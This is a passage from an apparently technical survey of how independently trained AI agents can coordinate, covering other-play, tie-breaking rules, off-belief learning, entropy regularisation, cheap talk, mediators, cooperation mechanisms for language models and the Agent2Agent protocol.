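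Over repeated meetings, the agent can learn which kind of partner it has. The table gives the expected number of successful passes in ten meetings for two ways of responding to a collision. In both cases, the robot chooses its first side at random and stays on the same side after a success.

| After a collision | Partner that never changes sides | Partner that uses the same method |
|---|---|---|
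| Take the side the partner just took | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Choose at random again | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Copying is the best reply to a partner with fixed habits, so a developer who trains only against such partners will produce a robot that copies. When two of these robots meet, half of all pairs pass on the first attempt and every later one. In the other half, both robots switch sides after each collision, so they never pass.

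## Other-play and training for unknown partners

Two robots that copy their partners can fail together because each developer prepared its robot for partners with fixed habits. Developers can instead agree on a training method whose separate runs produce compatible agents. The best-known such method is other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020. Like a label-free selection rule, it favours strategies that still work when the partner labels things differently.

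### The lever game

Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They can't talk and have no shared names for the levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets that lever's reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

In ordinary self-play, a pair trains together and can learn to match, so it settles on one of the nine better levers. Which one depends on the random numbers used in training, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

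Other-play trains an agent to do well with relabelled versions of its training partner. For a pair of strategies π¹ and π², it maximises

J_OP(π) = (1/|Φ|) · Σ J(π¹, φ(π²)).

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the sum runs over every φ in Φ, and φ(π²) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling φ. The result is the agent's average score across all the relabelled partners, each counted equally. A plan to pull the third lever scores 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine better levers. A plan to pull the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because that lever has no counterpart and no relabelling moves it. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which self-play avoids. The 1988 rule would also choose it, for the same reason that it chose red in the colour game.

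Developers can add other-play to most self-play methods. In each practice game, other-play randomly swaps the interchangeable labels separately for each agent, so a private code based on those labels stops working.

Hu and colleagues argued that developers who agreed on other-play would have no reason to abandon it. Without labels, a training method must be equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a strategy, and other-play finds the strategy that does best under this restriction. Their proof assumed that there is only one such strategy.

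### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the symmetry between the five card colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing anything that matters, provided the same rearrangement applies throughout the game. Adding other-play raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.

Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable also improved cross-play. These agents averaged 17.65 in cross-play without other-play and 22.07 with it. Among agents trained with other-play, those with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, but those with larger networks developed different strategies.

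Some private codes still work after relabelling. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Swapping the colours does not disrupt this code because it treats them all alike, but a partner from another training run may still misunderstand it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On identical decks, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The test was small, but it suggested that removing arbitrary codes can also help agents play with humans. Newer methods have since beaten the 2020 cross-play scores.

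### When other-play has several answers

Treutlein and colleagues made the problem precise by treating the developers themselves as players. In their label-free coordination game, each developer receives a copy of the same cooperative game with the names shuffled at random, uses a training method to produce strategies for every seat, and supplies the agent for its own seat. The agents then play together under the original names. Every developer gets the team's score, averaged over all the ways of shuffling the names. The label-free coordination problem is to find the best single method to recommend to all the developers.

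Other-play can fail at this task even in a small game. Two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and see each other's choice after the first round. Since the levers are interchangeable, both agents choose at random in the first round and average 0.

If the agents match in the first round, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Relabelling the levers does not affect either plan, because each lever keeps its new name for both rounds. If the agents mismatch in the first round, one would have to switch while the other repeated. Nothing distinguishes the agents, so they choose at random again and average 0. Each plan therefore earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 with a partner that uses the same plan.

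If one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second. The average total is then −0.5:

| | Second agent: repeat | Second agent: switch |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: repeat | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First agent: switch | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The developers face the corridor problem again, but now they have to match plans instead of sides. Both plans maximise the other-play objective, so a training run may find either. Treutlein and colleagues did 320 runs, and each plan emerged in about half of them.

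### Adding a published tie-break

Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking function to other-play. The function gives every plan a number, and developers choose the plan with the highest one. Exactly one plan must have the highest number, and which plan that is must not depend on the names in a developer's copy of the game. Other-play with such a function solves the label-free coordination problem. It is also an equilibrium of the developers' game, since no developer can gain by using a different method while the others use this one.

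In the two-lever game, the function could simply favour the plan in which an agent's two choices are more alike, which is "repeat". To get a function that works more generally, Treutlein and colleagues used a small neural network as a hash function, a way of turning data into a number that serves as an identifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Train several sets of strategies with other-play, starting each from different random numbers.
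2. Play 2,048 games with each set and record what happens.
3. Remove the names from each record by calling the first lever that appears 0 and the next new one 1. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0".
4. Feed the records into a network whose weights are random but fixed by a shared seed, and average the numbers it returns. To avoid favouring either agent, include each record with the agents in both orders.
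5. Keep the set of strategies with the highest average.

The untrained network supplies an arbitrary ranking that every developer can reproduce. In effect, the method adds a published, deterministic selection rule to a training procedure. Other-play finds the plans that still work after relabelling, and the rule chooses among them.

Without the tie-break, agents in the two-lever game averaged −0.03 in cross-play. Choosing the best of two training runs raised the average to 0.14, choosing from four raised it to 0.48, and choosing from eight or more raised it to the maximum of 0.50. A developer can choose the preferred plan only if at least one run produces it. If each run is equally likely to produce either plan, the chance that none of eight runs produces the preferred one is 1 in 256.

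Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless considered such an arbitrary ranking unsatisfactory for zero-shot coordination. They would accept a tie-break based on a natural preference that all developers might share, such as a preference for simplicity. Their networks had no such preference. Only 4 of the 20 random seeds favoured "repeat", which the researchers considered the more reasonable plan.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a game in which every optimal plan seemed unreasonable. It has two rounds like those above and a third in which only the first agent has a task, worth 1. This task distinguishes the agents, so after a mismatch in the first round, one can move while the other stays. The four optimal plans differ in who moves after a mismatch and whether both agents repeat or switch after a match. Each plan earns 2 when both agents follow it. In cross-play, agents averaged 0.90 without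 a tie-break and 1.97 with one that chose from 32 runs. Treutlein and colleagues would have preferred agents to choose at random after a mismatch, because the third-round task is no reason for one agent to move rather than the other. That plan would earn only 1.5, so no optimal method for their problem can select it.

These objections are strong for an agent that must cooperate with people, who cannot be expected to know the network's weights, but they matter much less to firms that can publish a standard. Treutlein and colleagues themselves suggest that a central authority could recommend an arbitrary tie-breaking function to all developers.

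### A direct comparison with Harsanyi and Selten

Treutlein and colleagues compared other-play with the 1988 rule in a version of the two-round game with ten levers. A match still scores 1 and a mismatch −1. Under both methods, the agents choose at random in the first round, so they match one time in ten and their average score for that round is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

Under other-play, agents that match in the first round repeat their choice. Switching no longer works, because there are nine other levers to choose from. Agents that mismatch choose at random between the two levers they have just pulled, and average 0. The second round is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which brings the total for both rounds to −0.7.

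Under the 1988 rule, the agents choose at random among all ten levers again, even if they have just matched. Their expected payoff in the second round is another −0.8, for a total of −1.6.

| First round | Second round under other-play | Second round under the 1988 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Match (10 percent) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Mismatch (90 percent) | 0 | −0.8 |

The difference comes from how each method describes the game. The 1988 rule's standard form treats each point of choice as separate, so a relabelling can rename the levers in the second round without renaming them in the first. This counts as a symmetry because the second round's rewards do not depend on what happened in the first. Such a relabelling turns "pull the same lever again" into "pull some other lever", so a rule that respects all these symmetries cannot single out the lever that worked. Other-play gives each lever one name throughout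 the game, so a relabelling has to rename it in both rounds.

Subgame consistency leads to the same result, because the second round is a game in its own right once the agents have seen each other's first choices.

Treutlein and colleagues call their comparison informal. The 1988 rule was not designed for the game descriptions that other-play uses, and they translated between the two without a full proof. They note that the standard form would also stop agents from learning what each other's messages mean. Other-play can have the opposite problem, since in the two-lever game it recognises too few symmetries to rule out either plan. They ask whether an intermediate definition of symmetry would allow as much coordination as possible without creating ties.

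The example is a problem for how the 1988 rule treats history, but not for selection rules in general. If the agents share an order for the levers, a rule can have each of them pull the first lever twice, for a total of 2. History is useful mainly when agents lack such a shared order, and it becomes more useful with more rounds. Tewolde and colleagues observe that respecting symmetries need not hurt players who repeat a coordination game, since they can repeat a match once they find one.

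### Off-belief learning

Other-play does not remove codes that treat all labels alike, such as using any colour to mean "play the fifth card". In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that prevents agents from reading hidden meanings into each other's actions.

They illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, also for 1 point.

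Under self-play, Alice and Bob learn a code, such as "on" for cat, and earn 10. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, half the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10, so the average is 0. If Alice shows Bob the animal instead, they earn 10 − 3 = 7 without needing a code.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed strategy π₀, usually one that acts at random. It then trains a strategy π₁ that acts as if π₀ had chosen every past action and π₁ will choose every future one. Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. Alice knows that he will ignore the light but will guess correctly if he sees the animal, so she pays 3 to show it to him. If she had trained only to do well with a random partner, she would have expected Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal, and would have ended the game.

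More exactly, after seeing a history τ, the agent chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(*a* | τ)/T),

where Q is the action's expected score under these assumptions and T is a small positive constant that controls how random the agent's choices are. Hu and colleagues proved that π₀ and T determine π₁ completely. The reason is easiest to see by working backwards. Before the last move, π₀ fixes the agent's beliefs about the past, and there is no future play to predict. This determines the last move, which then determines the one before it, and so on. Ordinary self-play has no such starting point, because what an action means depends on the strategy that the agents are still learning.

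Developers who share the starting strategy π₀ and T would therefore get the same strategies without listing any symmetries. In Hanabi, agents that took every hint literally scored 20.92. Developers can then use π₁ as the new starting strategy, so that agents draw simple inferences from their partners acting sensibly, and repeat the process for further levels.

This is close to a selection rule, but the strategies it returns need not form an equilibrium. Hu and colleagues show only that the strategies form an approximate equilibrium if repeating the process eventually stops changing them. The method applies to games in which agents take turns and share one payoff, so it doesn't help in the corridor, where both robots move at once.

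### Learning the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A person can work these out from the rules of Hanabi, but finding them all may be impractical in a large simulated world. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents can learn useful relabellings from experience. Each developer trains several strategies by self-play, searches for relabellings of actions and observations that leave the strategies' scores nearly unchanged, and then uses those relabellings for other-play.

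This definition is broader than the original because it allows a relabelling to change how the game unfolds, as long as it turns good strategies into other good ones. Training therefore prepares agents for a wider range of partners. In Hanabi, five agents that each learned 11 relabellings averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour arrangements.

The method can make agents play worse with familiar partners. In one simulated kitchen task, it raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from about 162 to 28. Most of the reduction in the gap between the two scores therefore came from worse play with familiar partners. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that learned relabellings also do not settle the choice between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game.

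### Training with more randomness

A simpler approach is to reward agents for keeping their choices random during training. Many training methods already include a small reward like this, called an entropy bonus, to encourage exploration. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that with a large enough bonus, training has only one possible end point, whatever strategies the agents start with. That end point respects every symmetry of the game, without anyone having to list the symmetries.

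At the end of high-entropy training, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/α), where Q(*a*) is the action's expected score and α is the size of the entropy bonus. The limiting logit equilibrium uses the same formula, with λ = 1/α. Unlike that rule, high-entropy training stops while choices are still random enough to guarantee a single solution, and the developer then makes each agent always take its most probable action. That action is the best reply to a partner that still makes many random choices, so the final strategies may not form an equilibrium.

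In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. The increase was larger with five players, from 0.32 to 21.27 when α was raised from 0.01 to 0.08. The table lists the two-player results beside the earlier ones. The papers used different base methods, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same paper.

| Source | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
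|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2020) | Leading method at the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | With other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Standard method | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| | With other-play, known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| | With other-play, learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Standard method, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
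| | Standard method, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| | Off-belief learning, six levels | 24.35 | 24.30 |

A standard method with one changed setting did slightly better than off-belief learning, which was designed for this problem. Specialised methods may have seemed better partly because they were compared with poorly tuned alternatives.

The proof covers an idealised form of training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about ordinary training steps after finding a mistake in its proof. Agents trained with different values of α were nearly compatible only when the values were high enough and close together. Some types of network needed much higher values than others, so a standard would have to specify a range of α for each type.

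Too much randomness can also prevent useful cooperation. Suppose showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3. If Bob then guesses correctly, the reward is 10 − 8 = 2, which is still better than ending the game for 1. But during high-entropy training, Bob sometimes guesses wrong even after seeing the animal, so showing it becomes a bad risk and Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy bonus was so high that agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

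### Tests beyond repeated runs

Most of these experiments compare agents from repeated runs of one team's program, but rival firms would write their own programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training other-play agents in Yokai with 22 versions of a program, which differed in details such as network size and learning schedule. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. In the remaining 11, agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, and agents from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error.

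This is encouraging for Treutlein and colleagues' stricter version of the problem, in which developers share ideas but no code. A firm could also filter out poor versions by itself, since self-play does not require another firm's agent. But one team chose all the variations and tested only one training method in one game. Firms working from a written description might differ in ways the team did not consider.

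Firms might also choose different methods. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play that cooperated better than agents designed for unfamiliar partners when paired with agents built by other methods. A method can therefore produce agents that work well with one another without preparing them for partners outside the agreement.

Agents can have low cross-play scores even when their conventions do not conflict. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) examined a popular test in which two simulated cooks prepare soup together. Agents often failed with new partners, mostly because the partners' movements led to situations that the agents had not seen in training. Gessler and colleagues collected such situations from games between different agents and used them as starting points for ordinary self-play. This broader practice raised the average cross-play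 score from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another, close to the self-play score of 200.

The researchers then designed harder kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Agents trained by self-play invented signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter, which new partners misread. Other-play improved the cross-play score in all six kitchens, but often not by much. In one, the score rose from −55 to 4, while the same other-play agents scored 122 with their training partners. In some kitchens, no fixed strategy is enough because the cooks have to develop a code during the game by seeing which deliveries succeed. The researchers also had to work out the symmetries separately for each layout.

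*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that other-play can help only as far as a game's symmetries allow. It proposes using what both agents are attending to as an additional signal, which remains informative when no symmetries are left. This brings back the kind of context that focal points rely on.

### Agents with different payoffs

Almost all of this work assumes that the agents share one payoff. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, extended other-play to agents with their own payoffs. Each agent *i* maximises its own average score,

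J_OPⁱ(π) = average of Jⁱ(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ)),

where the average covers every way of giving each of the *n* agents its own relabelling.

Other-play has been used in simulations of social networks of up to 1,000 agents. The agents try to guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1, and are rewarded both for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours. Without other-play, they could all learn to start by guessing 1, and so agree before receiving any evidence. Other-play prevents this by giving each agent a random relabelling of 0 and 1.

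When Seier and colleagues rewarded only agreement, a new convention appeared. Each agent had a private clue about the hidden value, and the group could agree equally well by all following their clues or all guessing the opposite. Both plans survive relabelling, as "repeat" and "switch" do. The researchers removed the clues in this case, which is reasonable in a simulation, but developers of real agents usually cannot remove the information that makes several plans possible.

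The extension also provides no way to choose whose preferred equilibrium the agents should play. In the battle of the sexes, the only nontrivial symmetry swaps both the agents and the places. The relabellings that Seier and colleagues use keep every agent in its own role, so they have no effect here, and separate training runs could still settle on different places.

If developers include the swap and train the agents to maximise their total payoff, each agent goes to its favourite place half the time. They meet in half of games and earn 1 each on average, more than the 0.75 from the mixed equilibrium. But this plan is not self-enforcing, because an agent whose partner chooses at random would earn 1.5 by always going to its own favourite. A firm that cares only about its own payoff therefore has a reason to change its agent.

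A selection rule can handle such a game because it need not assume that the agents share a goal. Given a shared order of the agents, it can select "both at A", which neither agent gains by leaving. It also requires no training, so two firms get the same strategies if they describe the game identically and compute the answer exactly. Trained agents are only approximately alike, and a tie-break helps them only if each firm's training finds the preferred plan.

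Training has the advantage in large games. Treutlein and colleagues consider the 1988 solution infeasible to compute for the large games that interest them, whereas several of the methods above produce agents that play Hanabi almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. Developers could use a selection rule for small encounters between rival firms' agents and an agreed training method for large cooperative tasks. The standard would then also have to specify which method applies to each game, since an agent following a computed equilibrium may fail to coordinate with one that has learned a different strategy.

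## Agreement by communication and mediation

Selection rules and other-play are designed for agents that can't talk before they act, but many real agents can. If the first robot in the corridor announces that it is going left, the second can go left too, and neither needs a rule for choosing equilibria. Talking works less well when the second robot has reason to doubt the message, or when both robots speak at once.

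### When a message is believable

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, they bind nobody and they can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message about what its sender will do. The message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out if it expected the receiver to believe it. It is self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it if and only if it is true. "I am going left" passes both tests in the corridor, because a robot that meant to go right would crash if its partner believed the message.

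A message that passes both tests can still be ignored. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender gains nothing by sending informative ones. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd between people who share a language. AI agents from rival firms share a language only if someone defines it, so communication also requires a published standard, though it could be as short as a list of codes for "left" and "right".

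Agents that communicate can reach outcomes that a rule without labels cannot. In the colour game, such a rule selects red, which gives each player a payoff of 10, but a single message naming blue gets each player 12.

### Aumann's objection

In the crate game, a robot that carries parcels gets 3 if its partner goes to the crate and 2 if its partner also carries parcels. A robot therefore does better if its partner goes to the crate, whatever it plans to do itself, and would promise to go there even if it planned to carry parcels. This means the promise is not self-signaling, although it is self-committing, since a robot that expects its partner at the crate does best to go too. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in such games an agreement on the better equilibrium gives no information about what the players will do.

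Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Harsanyi as writing in 1995 that this argument had convinced him to stop using payoff dominance, which is why the 1988 and 1995 versions of his theory disagree about the crate. The argument also applies to agents that announce which rule they follow. A robot could claim to run the 1988 version, which selects the crate, and then carry parcels. A claim to run the 1995 version is easier to believe, because no robot gains by falsely promising to carry parcels.

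Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's argument is compelling if the sender chooses its action before its message. If the sender speaks first and expects to be believed, however, it should keep its word, because doing so earns it 4 rather than 3. A robot's partner usually can't see which order the robot's software follows.

### Experiments with people

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's objection on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds against different opponents. The study used two games, each with a safe equilibrium and a risky one that was better for both players. In the first game, the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, so the objection did not apply. In the second, a player who chose the safe action did better if the partner took the risk, as in the crate game. In half the sessions,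 both players announced their intentions simultaneously before choosing.

| | Reached the better equilibrium | Actions did not match |
|---|---|---|
| First game, no messages | 2% | 30% |
| First game, messages | 70% | 13.5% |
| Second game, no messages | 5.5% | 27% |
| Second game, messages | 18.5% | 47% |

In the second game, messages made miscoordination more common. Players announced the risky action about equally often in both games. After both players had announced it, more than 96 percent of choices were risky in the first game, but fewer than half were in the second.

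Charness got a very different result in Barcelona, using games to which the objection also applies. One player sent the other a message stating an intended action, and then both players chose. They reached the better equilibrium 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate but only 12 percent of those did, so senders did not simply feel bound by their messages. When senders had to choose their action before writing, behaviour moved towards Aumann's prediction, as Farrell had suggested.

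The number of speakers does not obviously explain the difference between the two studies. In an earlier experiment that Charness cites, on a game like the first one in Manchester, pairs reached the better equilibrium in 0 percent of games without messages, 53 percent with one speaker and 90 percent with two. Senders who promised to take the risk did so 94 percent of the time in Barcelona, but only 45 percent in Manchester's second game. A developer therefore can't assume that promises are kept at any fixed rate. A robot in the crate game should act on a promise only if it is more than ⅔ sure that its partner will keep it.

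### Competing proposals

If only one agent can speak in the battle of the sexes, it names its favourite place and the other agent goes there, so both agents want to be the speaker. If they announce plans at the same moment and each names its own favourite, they still haven't agreed where to meet.

In the corridor, the robots can each announce a random side and repeat this until they agree. After three rounds, there is a one-in-eight chance that they still haven't agreed. If they then make a final guess, the overall chance of a collision is one in sixteen.

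Repeated rounds of talk help much less when the agents' interests differ. Suppose the agents in the battle of the sexes each name a place at the same time. If they name the same place, they go there; otherwise they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each 0.75 on average. In the symmetric equilibrium of this longer game, each agent names its favourite 90 percent of the time. The first agent, which prefers A, expects 0.975 whether it names A (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.75) or B (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 1). One round of talk therefore raises each agent's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.975. A second round adds less than 0.03, and no number of rounds raises the average above 1.

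That limit fits a theorem Rabin published in 1994. With enough rounds of talk, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because a player can always give up and let the other choose. In this game that minimum is 1, whereas a shared coin toss is worth 2. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid convention may do better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation. A standard could supply such a convention by ranking the speakers, or by telling agents to exchange random bits as described earlier.

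### How much the agents have to exchange

Agents that initially know only their own payoffs have to learn something about the other agents' payoffs. The simplest method is for each agent to send its whole payoff table. In the battle of the sexes, each table contains four numbers. With twenty agents that have two actions each, a table contains about a million numbers, or 8 megabytes in double precision, and every additional agent doubles its size.

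Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How long to equilibrium?* that the number of bits agents must transmit to reach a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, can grow exponentially with the number of agents, whatever method they use. A selection rule returns a Nash equilibrium, so agents that must learn one another's payoffs by communicating before they apply it face the same bound. The bound doesn't apply to agents that all download the same payoff table from a building operator, because they already know one another's payoffs.

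Reaching a correlated equilibrium takes far less communication, an amount that grows only polynomially with the number of agents, but the equilibrium reached may be a poor one.

### Messages that may not arrive

Ariel Rubinstein's email game, published in 1989, shows how a slightly unreliable channel can undo an agreement. Suppose a heavy crate is waiting on half of all days and only the first of two robots can see it. On other days, both should carry parcels. When there is a crate, the first robot's radio sends a message, the second robot's radio automatically confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. If each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, the radios exchange about a hundred messages on average.

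Two robots that reason carefully will still never go to the crate. If the second robot receives nothing, there is probably no crate, so it carries parcels. If the first robot sees a crate but gets no confirmation, either its message or the reply was lost. Its message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, and in that case the second robot is carrying parcels. The first robot therefore puts the chance that its partner will go to the crate below one half, well short of the ⅔ it needs, so it carries parcels too. The same argument then applies to a robot whose second message goes unconfirmed, and so on, however many messages are confirmed.

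The argument works because going to the crate is worthwhile only if the other agent is more likely than not to go too. Unreliable confirmations therefore favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, as noisy payoff readings do.

A standard can prevent the problem by banning confirmations. If the first robot sends one message and goes to the crate, it can be 99 percent sure that its partner will follow. Its expected payoff is 3.96 from going and 2.99 from carrying parcels. The second robot goes whenever it receives the message, knowing that the first is already on its way.

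### Mediators

Agents can avoid much of this conversation by letting a trusted mediator tell each of them what to do. The mediator's instructions are meant to form a correlated equilibrium, as the shared coin toss did. Both agents saw the whole plan in that example, but a mediator can also tell each agent only its own part, which sometimes works better.

Suppose two vehicles meet at a junction where each can slow down or keep its speed. Both get 6 if both slow down. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A mediator picks, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes in which at least one vehicle slows down, and privately tells each vehicle its own part. A vehicle told to slow down knows that the other is equally likely to slow down or not, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A vehicle told to keep its speed knows that the other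 will slow down, so it gets 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. Each vehicle averages 5, compared with 4.5 if a public coin decided which one slowed down.

A mediator still has to select an equilibrium. Van Damme classes correlated equilibrium as a coarsening of Nash equilibrium, meaning that it allows more outcomes, so the mediator has more to choose from and needs its own rule, such as choosing the most evenly spread distribution. A mediator helps because only one machine has to describe the game, do the computation and break ties. Finding an equilibrium with a high total payoff may still be hard. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find even an approximate correlated equilibrium with any meaningful guarantee about total payoff in every game. This problem does not arise in some classes of games, where every approximate correlated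 equilibrium achieves a large fraction of the best possible total.

A mediator may not know the agents' payoffs in advance. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) describes one that gradually learns them by making recommendations, offering payments and observing only the final outcome of each game. It then steers the agents towards the correlated equilibrium that is best for the mediator, so the agents' owners have a reason to care who runs it. The average payment shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/8) over *T* rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

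The provider of a popular language model could become a mediator without anyone appointing it. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses models that advise many clients at once, and proves that shared advice can change equilibrium behaviour only if one model may advise players in more than one role in the same interaction, as when both drivers at a junction ask the same assistant. In the paper's coordination games, clients of the more widely used model earn higher payoffs. A selection rule shared across firms would remove that advantage, because clients of different models would coordinate as well as clients of the same one.

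### Mediators and contracts for language models

*Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (Liu, Riemer and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a mediator trained to help language-model agents coordinate in repeated games. Without a mediator, the agents often settled on equilibria with low total payoffs. The mediator learned by trial and error from the group's total payoff, without access to the agents' internals. It did significantly better than never intervening or always intervening, and matched mid-tier hand-designed mediators. It also learned not to intervene in games where the agents already coordinated.

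With the prompt that suited it best, the trained mediator beat the best hand-written one, but it generalised poorly to other prompts. Firms write their own prompts, so a mediator trained on one firm's agents might do badly with another's.

A second study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four mechanisms for helping agents cooperate, mainly in games like the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a selection rule would have to choose it. The study instead changed the game by adding one of the four mechanisms.

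Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the results. Six models played one another in five problems and made more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives average scores across four of the problems, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
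| Reputation, longer record | The partner's past games, and those of its past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, short record | The partner's own recent games | 0.321 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediation | A third party that agents can let choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.801 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can work equally well. The researchers proved that each one can support an outcome as an equilibrium if every player strictly prefers that outcome to an equilibrium of the original game. But the proof does not rule out other equilibria, so adding a mechanism can create an equilibrium-selection problem in a game that did not have one.

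Mechanisms differ in how much of that problem they leave. If a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to its partner, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating then never yields less than defecting. With repetition, however, "always defect" remains an equilibrium, and an agent has to guess whether its partner is following it.

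Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did well because agents could easily see how they changed the game. He adds that the reputation systems gave agents a history but no agreed norm for interpreting it, which a shared rule could provide. The ranking applies only to the versions tested. Agents picked each contract or mediator by proposing options and voting, which may explain some of the success.

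The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful models became more common. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because the one model that sometimes cooperated died out. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Developers who copy the most successful models would therefore move towards cooperation under any of these three mechanisms, and away from it without one.

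### What the Agent2Agent standard settles

Companies have already agreed on a standard for how agents communicate. Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August 2025, that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. That foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

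A2A defines four main objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work with a recorded state, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the task's result. The protocol treats agents as opaque, so neither sees the other's plans or internal reasoning.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* helps agents choose how to connect. Each agent's card lists its available connections in order of preference, and the client picks one that it supports. Only the client chooses, so the agents don't clash. Once connected, an agent can ask for more information or reject a task. But neither the protocol's operations nor its data formats include a way to choose among several acceptable outcomes. Two A2A agents in the battle of the sexes could exchange proposals indefinitely without breaking the protocol's rules.

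Developers could add a selection rule through the protocol's extensions. If an agent's card marks an extension as required, the agent must return an error to any client that does not declare support for it. An incompatible new version needs a new identifier, and agents must not silently fall back to an older version. These provisions would stop a robot running Harsanyi's 1988 rule from unknowingly working with one running the 1995 rule. But declaring support is cheap talk, since an agent can list an extension on its card and then ignore it.

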